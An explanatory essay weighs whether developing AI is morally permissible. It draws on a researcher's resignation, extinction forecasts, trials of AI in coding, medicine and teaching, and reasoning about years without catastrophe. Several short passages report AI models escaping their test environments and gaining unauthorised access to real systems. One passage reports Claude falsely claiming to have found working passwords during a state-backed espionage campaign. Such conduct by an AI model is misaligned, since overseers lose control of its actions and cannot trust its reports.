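# Whether AI development is morally permissible when its worst predicted harms have not been observed

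## What is being asked, and what does the answer turn on?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, code or actions in response to instructions. Many people use it every day, and the companies that make it keep training more capable versions. Some of the researchers who do this work believe that a later version could kill everyone. Nothing like that has happened, so the case that it could rests on arguments and forecasts, whereas AI's present benefits and harms are documented. People have to decide now whether it is morally permissible to continue developing AI.

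The problem reached a mass audience on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had worked for about three years, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage at which a model is trained on vast amounts of data. In a series of posts on X he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work; it does not yet exist. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. His charge was narrower than the headlines suggested. As Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon called the companies'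 safety work inadequate given the pressure under which researchers do it, but did not call it fake. He also denied that private companies should decide alone whether to develop this kind of technology.

Two people still at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger leads the company's alignment science, which is research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads its work on overseeing advanced models, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported both statements and cautioned that warnings this vague are impossible to validate.

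Critics objected to the vagueness. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon offered no proof, no documents and no project that a regulator could shut down. Coxon conceded in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared what the race would lead it to do later. Jensen Huang, whose company makes the chips on which most large AI models run, put the chance that the world ends in 2030 at zero and called such predictions "not grounded in science" (CBS News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*).

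Statements like Coxon's and Hubinger's are good evidence of what developers believe but much weaker evidence of what AI will do. Huang's figure of zero is also a forecast. If science cannot yet support any probability of extinction, that is a reason to give no number, including zero. The speakers' finances don't settle much either. Huang sells the chips, while Coxon gave up unvested Anthropic shares but kept his OpenAI shares, whose value he later promised to donate. This leaves open the moral question of whether the companies may continue if nobody can prove the danger or rule it out.

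### Three acts under one name

"AI development" covers at least three acts: using today's systems, as a person might, and training more capable ones or trying to build superintelligence, as a company might. One of these acts may be permissible even if another is not. Training more capable systems means working at the "frontier", the industry's term for the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time.

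Coxon judges using AI, training it and pursuing recursive self-improvement differently. In November 2026 he recommended that ordinary users keep using chatbots, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026). He was stricter about training. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* quotes him as saying that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". His firmest demand, in The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), was that Anthropic refuse to pursue recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems autonomously build their successors. He thinks this could compress decades of research into months and yield highly dangerous systems by the end of 2027. Senator Bernie Sanders drew a similar distinction when he announced a bill that would pause AI development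 but ban superintelligence.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants companies to slow the rate at which models improve without halting training, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. In The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says there's '0% chance' that world will end in 2030*, Huang says the industry should go "as fast as we can" but never ship an unsafe product. This distinction between building and shipping is hard to defend after the summer of 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Damage can therefore occur before a company ships anything.

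Another proposal sorts systems by design instead of capability. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Newport says the danger comes from one kind of agent. He describes an agent as an ordinary program that repeatedly sends a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) a description of a goal and a situation, then carries out whatever step the model returns. Most agents are harmless coding tools. The worrying ones have hacking tools, a model without its usual safeguards, few checks on their actions, and days of running time with nobody watching. Newport doubts that such agents can become superintelligent on their own, but he still thinks the companies are behaving recklessly. His position shows that a person can reject the extinction forecast and condemn part of the work. He also claims that the companies could drop these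 agents while losing almost none of their projected revenue, though he gives no figures.

The three acts are not wholly separate. Customers' payments help finance the next round of training, so a user who thinks that training is wrong has at least some reason to ask whether subscribing is wrong too. And if AI systems increasingly help build their successors, as Amodei believes they do, no clear event marks when training a better model becomes building a superintelligence. A rule that permits the first and forbids the second needs someone to decide where the boundary lies before a company crosses it.

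### The terms

An act is permissible if it is not morally wrong. It does not have to be the best option available. For example, it is permissible to spend a free Saturday watching television, even if visiting a lonely relative would be better. Someone who defends AI development as permissible therefore does not have to show that it is the best use of the money. But pointing out that no statute forbids it is not enough, because legal acts can still be wrong. Breaking a promise to a friend, for instance, is usually legal and often wrong.

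Harm has a plain sense, in which a person ends up in a bad state such as injury, poverty or death. It also has a comparative sense, in which an act harms a person if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. A colleague who deliberately fails to pass on a job offer harms you in the comparative sense, although your life goes on as before. The comparative sense matters because it lets delay count as a harm. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits", and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, quoted in Prospect, makes the stronger claim that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". If AI would have found a cure in time, the patient who dies without it is worse off for the delay. It is less clear that the people who caused the delay harmed her. A neighbour who decides not to bake you a cake also leaves you worse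 off than you would have been, but few people would say that she harmed you.

A risk is a chance of harm. In easy cases the odds are well known, as when an insurer calculates how often drivers of a given age crash. Under deep uncertainty, people can name the possible outcomes but have no well-supported probabilities for them, as when an eighteen-year-old chooses between two careers that will each last forty years. Hubinger's 10% looks like an insurer's figure, but he offered it as a personal view, and there are no earlier superintelligences from which to calculate a rate.

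Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A raffle ticket with a one in 100 chance of winning £500 has an expected value of £5, so it isn't worth buying for £10. By the same arithmetic, a 10% chance of killing about eight billion people has an expected toll of 800 million deaths. In this debate, a catastrophe is harm to a large share of humanity, and an existential catastrophe is extinction or an equally permanent loss.

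### The argument for going on and the argument against

The permissive argument runs as follows.

1. The benefits of AI are demonstrated.
2. The grave harms are only predicted.
3. What is demonstrated outweighs what is only predicted.
4. Therefore it is permissible to develop AI.

The argument's appeal lies in its third premise. Anyone can describe a disaster, so if a description were enough to stop a technology, critics could stop any technology. People who benefit from a tool seem entitled to stronger evidence than a scenario before others take it away. Amodei (2026) made a version of this complaint in *The Adolescence of Technology*, even while warning of serious dangers. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 some of the loudest voices called for extreme actions "without having the evidence that would justify them".

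The opposing argument starts from the kind of harm at issue.

1. The harm would be irreversible and universal.
2. Its probability is not negligible.
3. No one may run such a risk for the sake of these gains.
4. Therefore it is not permissible to develop AI.

On this view, restraint cannot wait until the harm has been observed. Societies usually learn restraint from disasters that some people survive, and nobody would survive this one. Prospect makes this point using the work of Günther Anders, a philosopher who wrote after Hiroshima about the gap between what humans can produce and what they can imagine. The ethics of "never again" draws on memory, testimony and ruins, but with AI, people would have to recognise a catastrophe before any of these exist.

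Amodei objects to how the second premise treats probability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the picture of AI as a throw of dice with fixed odds, because the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train, test and restrain their models. He concludes that people should ask how to build AI as well as whether to build it. He is right that the risk depends on developers' conduct, so opponents must base their estimate of it on how companies actually behave. But his argument defends only developers who are careful enough, and Hubinger's admission that his own company has no plan for superintelligence leaves in doubt whether they are.

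The two conclusions contradict each other only if they concern the same act. The demonstrated benefits come from using today's systems, while the irreversible harm would come mainly from superintelligence, so a person could accept the permissive argument about today's systems and the opposing argument about superintelligence. Training more capable models lies in between. People would keep the benefits of existing products if training stopped tomorrow, so defenders of further training have to point to what the next models would add.

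### One standard of evidence

The benefits of the next models are mostly predictions. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and NDTV describes him as promising a world without poverty or disease. Those cures do not exist yet, so the largest benefits, like the largest harms, are predicted and have not been observed.

| | Benefits | Harms |
|---|---|---|
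| **Observed** | By Newport's account, millions of software developers use AI agents every day to write and debug code. | Fortune reports that models left their test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. |
| **Predicted** | Amodei expects that AI could cure most major diseases in 5–10 years and greatly accelerate economic growth. | The Indian Express reports Amodei's warning of botnets and hundreds of billions of dollars in damage; Axios reports Hubinger's estimate for extinction. |

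As stated, the permissive argument weighs observed benefits against predicted harms. Its defenders often add the end of disease to the benefits, which means they rely on a forecast while dismissing forecasts. There are two consistent ways to make the comparison. The first is to count only observed effects, such as useful tools and computer break-ins, and leave out both the end of disease and human extinction. The second is to include predictions of both benefits and harms, and to examine what mechanism would produce each outcome and how accurate similar predictions have been.

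Applying the same standard to the forecasts of cures and of extinction need not give them equal weight. The forecast of cures has some precedent. Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. Those cases show that medicine advances, but not that AI will cure most diseases within a decade. Extinction has no precedent, which makes that forecast harder to support, though we would expect none whether or not the danger is real. The consequences of error also differ. If the cures fail to arrive, researchers can keep looking for them, but no one can correct a mistaken belief that a superintelligence was safe.

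Whether the benefits of AI have been demonstrated depends on what it has done so far, both for people and to them. The grave harms are only predicted, but how reassuring that is depends on whether the absence of a catastrophe so far is evidence about later systems. The premise that these harms have a non-negligible probability rests partly on the failures of today's systems, and so on whether small failures are evidence about larger ones. It also rests on forecasts, and whether the demonstrated benefits outweigh the predicted harms depends on how reliable those forecasts are.

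The premise that no one may run such a risk for these gains raises several questions. Large enough expected benefits might justify some chance of catastrophe. Waiting might secure most of those benefits at a lower risk, which matters largely because the harm would be irreversible. Even if the expected benefits outweigh the risk, developers might not be entitled to impose it on people who have not agreed to it. Someone who argues that others would build the technology anyway can accept all of these premises and still dispute the conclusion about a single developer, on the grounds that no one might be safer if that developer stopped.

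## What benefits and harms has AI produced so far?

The permissive argument starts from the claim that AI's benefits are demonstrated. A better test of this claim than heavy use is to compare people who have AI with similar people who don't, on an outcome that matters for its own sake, such as whether a patient recovers. Heavy use does not demonstrate benefits, since people also use products that waste their time. Researchers published many such comparisons in 2025 and 2026, on subjects including programming, medicine and teaching.

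### Work

Programmers adopted generative AI early and in large numbers. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised the number of commits, which are saved batches of changes to code, by about 40%. The rise reached 140% with agents that write code alongside the programmer and 180% with agents that work alone.

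The gain was smaller for finished products. Developers with all of these tools worked on 50% more projects but put out only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that other people can install. Demirer and colleagues think this is because people still have to review the code and decide when it is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which is so far below 1 that more of one can hardly make up for a shortage of the other.

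They also looked at four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. More new apps appeared from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. Software does good mainly when somebody uses it, so the 180% figure, which measures activity, is weak evidence of benefit. But the study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

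Autocomplete alone raised releases by about 10%, against 30% for all the tools together, so more capable tools brought larger gains. This helps the case for further development. The evidence is observational, though, and Demirer and colleagues cite a randomised trial from 2025 in which AI agents made experienced programmers 19% less productive. The gains may also be uneven. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes an analysis of more than 30 million contributions by roughly 160,000 programmers, in which less experienced programmers used AI most and experienced programmers gained from it.

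### Medicine

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Kenya that tested whether generative AI improves patients' health. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without advice from a language model. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and deliver much of Kenya's primary care. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group.

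Those raw figures slightly favour working without AI, but the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, officers with AI saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the result is consistent with a useful benefit or with none. AI might prevent up to 13 failures per 1,000 patients or cause one more. The researchers would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rarer events, such as deaths. They found no sign that the advice had harmed anyone, but a trial of this size could easily miss a rare harm.

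The clinicians' work did improve. Experts more often rated the diagnosis and the treatment plan as appropriate when the officer had AI, which cost about four US cents per patient. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study by OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs these clinics, reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The later trial could not detect an improvement in patients' health, though fewer errors should lead to one. One reason may be that clinicians often did not follow good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious warnings and judged about 92% to be at least mostly safe and appropriate, but the clinicians had followed only a fifth of them in full.

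Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by 51% on average among people with depression who used Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy. The trial had 106 participants, and the comparison group was on a waiting list, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). Some people with depression improve without treatment, so Therabot can't be credited with the whole reduction. The trial also doesn't show that a chatbot is as good as a therapist, because it didn't compare the two. A March 2026 review on heart disease, *Digital Educational Strategies to Implement Evidence-Based Care for Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease*, found no clinical trial in which generative AI had improved outcomes such as blood pressure or lipid levels.

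Some of the best medical evidence for AI comes from a Swedish trial of software that reads breast scans. Researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with the software, which marked suspicious areas and decided whether a scan needed one radiologist or two. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI detected 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading by 44%.

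The university's headline, "fewer missed cancer cases", is a little too strong. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, the trial's final paper (2026), reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could easily be due to chance (p=0.41). The researchers set out to show only that screening with AI was not appreciably worse, and they succeeded. The software also helped radiologists catch a larger share of cancers, 80.5% compared with 73.8%, without more false alarms.

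Software that screens mammograms for cancer is a real benefit of AI, but it does not justify frontier development, because it is a different technology from the language models behind chatbots. Hospitals could go on using it, and engineers could go on improving it, even if nobody ever trained a more capable language model.

### Education

Experiments with AI tutors mostly show gains, though often small ones. *One Click Away* reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, where randomly assigned pupils used the Khan Academy website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during remedial maths sessions. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 53rd. It is hard to say how much the AI added, because the pupils also received Khan Academy's exercises and their gains were similar to those from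 Khan Academy practice.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found a larger effect. Access to AI raised students' test scores by 0.21 standard deviations, compared with a median of about 0.10 in trials of educational programmes. However, the advantage faded, and students with access to AI were more likely to break the rules of the first test, so part of the gain may not have been learning. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors with human tutors for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, and found equivalent gains. One AI tutor matched an expert human at roughly 1/918 of the cost per point gained. The statistical evidence for that tutor was borderline (p=.044), and the study tested about a dozen tutors, so the comparison needs to be repeated before a school relies on it.

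*Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026) found that students learning to write mathematical proofs got better homework marks once they had an AI tutor, but did no better in exams. Studies that measure only homework can therefore overstate the benefit of AI tutors.

### Harm to users and the public

The gravest harms people attribute to chatbots are deaths. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. A federal judge let most of her claims proceed in May 2025, and in January 2026 the company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed that November, four of them over suicides.

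A complaint gives one side's account, and a settlement leaves the question of cause undecided. Chat logs can show what a chatbot wrote, but not whether the person would have survived without it, which must be true for the chatbot to have harmed them in the comparative sense. AI's part in these documented deaths is therefore still an allegation. The allegations are reason enough for companies to take precautions, particularly as many people confide in products that nobody designed for that purpose. The researchers behind Therabot, quoted in Psychiatric News, point out that developers do not train or evaluate companion chatbots to treat clinical-level symptoms.

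The causal link is much clearer for sexual deepfakes. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) classes many of them as "harm by design", because apps that turn photographs of clothed people into nude images do their damage when they work as intended. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit record of harm from AI, holds dozens of such cases, and the victims are overwhelmingly women and girls. Recognising that they have been wronged doesn't require a forecast or a theory of machine behaviour.

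AI-enabled fraud is an equally real harm, but its total is harder to estimate. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about US$25 million after a video call in which the other participants were deepfakes of colleagues. AI's role is rarely this clear. Victims often cannot tell whether a voice on the phone was a clone or a human impression, or whether a person or a language model wrote a phishing email. Any total for "AI fraud" therefore depends heavily on guesses about whether the criminals used AI.

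In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations. It said the attackers broke into a small number of them and that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. Claude also hampered the campaign by claiming to have found passwords that did not work. This is Anthropic's own account, and outsiders had few technical details to check it against, though the company had some reason to keep the misuse of its own product quiet. Since then, AI agents have also gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests, with no attacker directing them.

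Only some of these cases count against frontier development. Hoffmann finds that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with how capable a model is, and many incidents involve narrow systems built for one task. An app that turns photographs of people into fake nudes is not a reason to stop training the next language model, just as cancer screening is not a reason to train it. The espionage case does count against frontier development, because the attackers relied on an advanced general-purpose model to do work that would otherwise have taken skilled people.

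### Young workers

The harm with the best data is a fall in employment among young workers in some occupations, though AI may not have caused it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do and divided them into five groups. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% after November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. In the other three groups it grew by about 10%. If employment in the exposed groups had grown at the same rate, there would have been about 110 young workers for every 100 in November 2022. There were about 89, which is 19% fewer.

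Older workers showed no comparable gap, and the economists found no widespread loss of jobs. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and did not appear where people mainly use it to help them work. We would expect this pattern if AI were the cause, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their findings are descriptive and should not be read as causal estimates. Employment in exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap shrinks when the comparison accounts for other differences between occupations.

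| What the comparison allows for | Employment change at ages 22–25, most exposed fifth of occupations relative to least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 points |
| Working from home | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
| Both of these and interest rates | −8.0 points (not statistically significant) |

The drop after controlling for education is hard to interpret. The job market for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may be best at the written, formal knowledge that degrees teach, in which case controlling for education also removes part of AI's effect.

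The main rival explanation is remote work. Junior staff need supervision and learn by watching colleagues, so they are worth less to a company whose employees work from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Taken separately, exposure to AI and suitability for remote work each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they put both into one model, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and often became undetectable. The two are easy to confuse because they affect largely the same occupations, with software developers ranking high on both and electricians low. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at the Federal Reserve think remote work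 could account for as much as 64% of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic.

The disagreement is unresolved. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's preferred measure of remote work, most of the gap they had found remained. Brynjolfsson's team tracks how many young people hold jobs, while Lambert and Schindler track the share of new hires who are junior. The Stanford data also run to mid-2026, while the hiring data stop in 2025, when companies were using weaker AI. It is fair to say that young people in exposed occupations are losing ground and that AI is a plausible cause, but not yet that the whole 19% is harm done by AI.

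### What incident databases count and miss

People who want a total for AI's harms often turn to the AI Incident Database. Hoffmann reports that it had collected more than 1,200 incidents since its launch in November 2020, including 279 added in the first part of 2025. The figure is easy to misread because it includes near misses, in which nobody was harmed, and covers algorithms of every sort, from search rankings to chatbots. One entry can also stand for many victims, because editors sometimes group related cases, so an entry on a "nudify" app might concern one schoolgirl or hundreds.

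The database's entries come from journalism, so they reflect what reporters find interesting. Reporters are more likely to cover a celebrity's cloned voice than an algorithm that turns down loan applicants. If the number of incidents doubles, AI may have become more dangerous, twice as many people may be using it, or newspapers may have started covering the subject more. Dividing incidents by the number of users would not show whether AI had become more dangerous, because nobody knows what share of harmful events the press reports.

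Hoffmann counts something as harm from AI only if there is a direct link between what a system did and what happened to someone. Under this definition, some possible harms could never be recorded, however good the reporting, because they don't occur as separate events. For example, pupils who rely on AI may learn less, and people who spend their evenings with an AI companion may see their friendships suffer. Similarly, a graduate who can't find work because of AI can't identify the program that took her place, and she may never learn that AI was involved.

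### No catastrophe, but plenty of harm

AI has already caused some harm. Strangers have used it to make sexual images of women and girls without their consent, and criminals have used cloned faces to steal money. No one has observed it cause a catastrophe. The laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices with biology measured a step towards a possible harm, not the harm itself. The permissive argument's second premise, that the grave harms are only predicted, therefore holds if "grave" means catastrophic. If "grave" also covers a single death, the premise is doubtful, because a chatbot is alleged to have encouraged someone's suicide.

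Benefits are also easier to measure than many harms. Companies that sell AI have a strong reason to fund studies of how much time it saves. The people who benefit are usually users, whom researchers can recruit and test a few weeks later. Victims are often people who never used the product, such as the girl in a faked photograph or the pensioner who answers a scam call, and a chatbot trial would not have enrolled them. Harms that develop slowly are even harder to measure. If relying on AI at 15 makes people worse at reasoning at 30, the effect won't be visible until long after they leave school. By then, nearly everyone their age may have used AI, leaving hardly anyone to compare them with.

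Researchers undercount benefits too. People who see a doctor in time after asking a chatbot about a rash, or whom a chatbot talks out of suicide, do not appear in any study. Their cases also don't lead to lawsuits, which can record conversations that ended in death. Free or cheap tools may be worth far more to their users than the revenue companies earn from them. The trial of nearly 10,000 patients in Kenya may also have missed health improvements that were too small for it to detect but that can still save many lives across a continent.

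The evidence on both benefits and harms has gaps, so nobody can calculate the net effect of AI so far, but the measurements do give a sense of scale. Generative AI has produced more code, somewhat more software, better clinical notes and modest gains in learning. Criminals and spies have also used it to hurt people, in ways that laws and courts already deal with, if imperfectly. A reasonable person could think that using today's systems is permissible on that record. But no benefit or harm so far is close in size to the end of most diseases or the end of humanity, so the record is not enough to decide whether to build systems that might cause either.

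## Does the absence of a catastrophe so far show that AI is safe?

No generative AI system has caused a catastrophe in almost four years of heavy use since ChatGPT came out. People who favour further development can cite this record as evidence that AI is safe. Opponents can reply that the record is unsurprising, because few people expected these systems to end the world. Both sides may be right, since the record can be good evidence against one danger and very weak evidence against another.

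### When silence is evidence

Suppose you come home, call your flatmate's name to find out whether she is in, and hear nothing. The silence is a good reason to think she is out if she nearly always answers, but hardly a reason if she usually wears headphones.

Silence is strong evidence that your flatmate is out only if she would probably have answered had she been in. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of such evidence. It is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival is true. If your flatmate answers nine times in ten when she is in, silence has a probability of 10% if she is in and 100% if she is out, so the ratio is ten to one in favour of her being out. If she wears headphones and answers one time in twenty, the probabilities are 95% and 100%, and the ratio is barely above one. Multiplying your starting odds by the ratio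 gives your new odds. If you first thought she was equally likely to be in or out, you should now put the chance that she is in at 9% if she normally answers and 49% if she wears headphones.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argues in a passage quoted by Econlib that absence of evidence is evidence of absence, contrary to the common saying. If hearing your flatmate answer when you call would make you more confident that they are in, then hearing nothing must make you less confident, because your present confidence is an average of what it would be in each case, weighted by how likely each case is. But the drop can be tiny. Animals rarely leave fossils, so a gap in the fossil record is weak evidence that a creature never lived.

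The absence of a catastrophe so far is evidence against a theory of AI catastrophe to the extent that one would probably have happened by now if the theory were true.

### Four quiet years

In an example with invented numbers, someone in late 2022 considers three hypotheses about AI. She gives a 10% probability to "present danger", the hypothesis that the current kind of system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. She gives 20% to "later danger", the hypothesis that AI becomes dangerous only above a level of capability that no system has yet reached. She gives the remaining 70% to the hypothesis that AI is safe. Four years then pass without a catastrophe.

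If the present danger hypothesis were true, the chance of four quiet years would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. Under either of the other hypotheses, four quiet years would be certain. She multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability by its chance of four quiet years, then divides each product by their total (94.1%) so that the results add up to 100%, apart from rounding.

| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of four quiet years | Before × chance | After |
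|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present danger | 10% | 41% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| Later danger | 20% | 100% | 20% | 21.3% |
| AI is safe | 70% | 100% | 70% | 74.4% |

Her belief in present danger has fallen by more than half, but her total belief in danger has fallen only from 30% to 25.6%, because most of her worry was about systems that nobody had built. She now thinks later danger slightly more probable, though the years without a catastrophe are no evidence for it. Its probability rose only because present danger became less probable, and she still thinks safety is three and a half times as likely as later danger, as she did in 2022.

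More years without a catastrophe would not help much if AI stayed at its current level. After a century of them, her estimate of present danger would be close to zero, but her estimate of later danger would settle at about 22%. Watching these systems could not lower the second estimate further, because they are too weak to be dangerous on either hypothesis.

Someone who had started with 25% on present danger and 5% on later danger would have learned more from the same four years. Her total would have fallen from 30% to about 18%. So two people who were equally worried in 2022 can reasonably disagree about how reassuring the record is.

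The forecasts people actually make are often harder to test than the present-danger hypothesis. Hubinger's 10% for extinction within a decade is about 1% a year if spread evenly. Suppose you give equal probability to that forecast and to the view that the risk is zero. After one year without extinction, you should still give the forecast a probability of 49.7%, and after ten years, 47.4%. The forecast implies a 90% chance of survival, so survival is only weak evidence against it. For the same reason, people who make such forecasts can't claim credit for not having been refuted.

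### What sixty uneventful releases would rule out

Surgeons face a similar problem when an operation has gone well every time so far. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) responded to surgeons who reported no deaths, or even no complications, from new keyhole operations. They recommended the "rule of three", which they took from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. A surgeon with 60 clean operations can therefore rule out a complication rate above 5%, but not a rate of 2%.

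The three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If each operation has a probability p of going wrong, the chance that n operations in a row go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is close to 3/n when n is large.

Suppose AI companies have made sixty major releases (an illustrative number) without a catastrophe. If releases were like operations, the rule would allow a risk of up to 5% per release. That record is therefore compatible, though only just, with about a 95% chance of at least one catastrophe over the next sixty releases.

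The rule gives the top of a range that starts at zero, so the true risk could be far lower than 5%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such limits compounds their pessimism, as happens when we carry the worst case through sixty further releases. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make a drug's unobserved side effects look more common than they are. So the 95% figure shows only that a count of uneventful releases is not enough to establish that the next sixty will be safe, not how likely a catastrophe is.

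The count is even weaker evidence for AI releases than for operations. Winkler, Smith and Fryback explain in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that the rule estimates a single probability shared by independent trials. Successive AI models aren't independent and don't share one probability.

Companies release new models largely because the new ones can do more. A newer model may work unattended for longer, use more tools and reach more people. Sixty releases are therefore more like sixty increasingly ambitious operations than one operation performed on sixty patients. Drug researchers who apply the rule of three to a subgroup, such as elderly patients, can count only the patients in that subgroup. Likewise, if only the latest three of the sixty AI models could do something dangerous, the relevant sample would be three. The rule of three doesn't work for so small a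 sample, but the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 63% on the chance of a catastrophe per release.

The trials are not independent either. Models from one company often share training data, methods and safeguards, and engineers increasingly use one model to help build the next. If all of them have the same undetected flaw, sixty releases may amount to only a handful of independent tests. With six such tests, the upper limit would be 39%. Dependence can also make AI safer, because engineers fix faults found in earlier models, so later models may carry less risk. The number of releases without a catastrophe can't show which effect is larger.

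Release may not even be the right event to count, since the break-outs of summer 2026 happened during tests.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a treatment caused no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Thoroughness matters little for an AI catastrophe, because nobody would overlook the death of a large share of humanity. The problem is limited exposure, since people have had almost four years with the weaker systems, a few months with the newest ones and no time with a superintelligence.

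### Russell's chicken and Hume's problem

A long record without harm can be misleading. In *The Problems of Philosophy*, Russell (1912) describes a man who feeds a chicken every day of its life and in the end wrings its neck. The chicken might have taken each meal as further proof that the man was its friend, but a man fattening a chicken for the table also feeds it every day until it is big enough. The meals are equally probable under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is one, and a thousand meals are no better evidence of friendship than one.

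The chicken is in the same position as a person who has seen only AI systems below the dangerous level. The story shows how a long and perfect record can be worthless as evidence, but it does not show that AI will turn out like the farmer. A hen kept for its eggs or as a pet has the same record of daily meals and may never be killed for food. The chicken would have had to learn something about farming to find out which kind of bird it was. Russell thought it needed "more refined views as to the uniformity of nature", and the equivalent for AI is understanding why present systems have been safe and whether those reasons will hold for stronger ones.

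The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume raised a more general problem. We expect the future to resemble the past, but our only evidence for this is that it has done so before, and relying on that evidence assumes what we are trying to prove. Hume did not conclude that people should stop learning from experience. According to the textbook chapter *The Problem of Induction*, he thought we learn from it by custom, which we need to survive.

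Hume's problem of induction adds almost nothing to the case against AI because it applies equally to everything. If it were a reason to stop training language models, it would also be a reason not to cross a bridge or eat bread. It applies just as much to predictions of catastrophe, which also rely on past patterns, such as the growth in what AI can do. Russell's chicken is more useful than Hume's general doubt because it points to a particular way in which the future might differ from the past.

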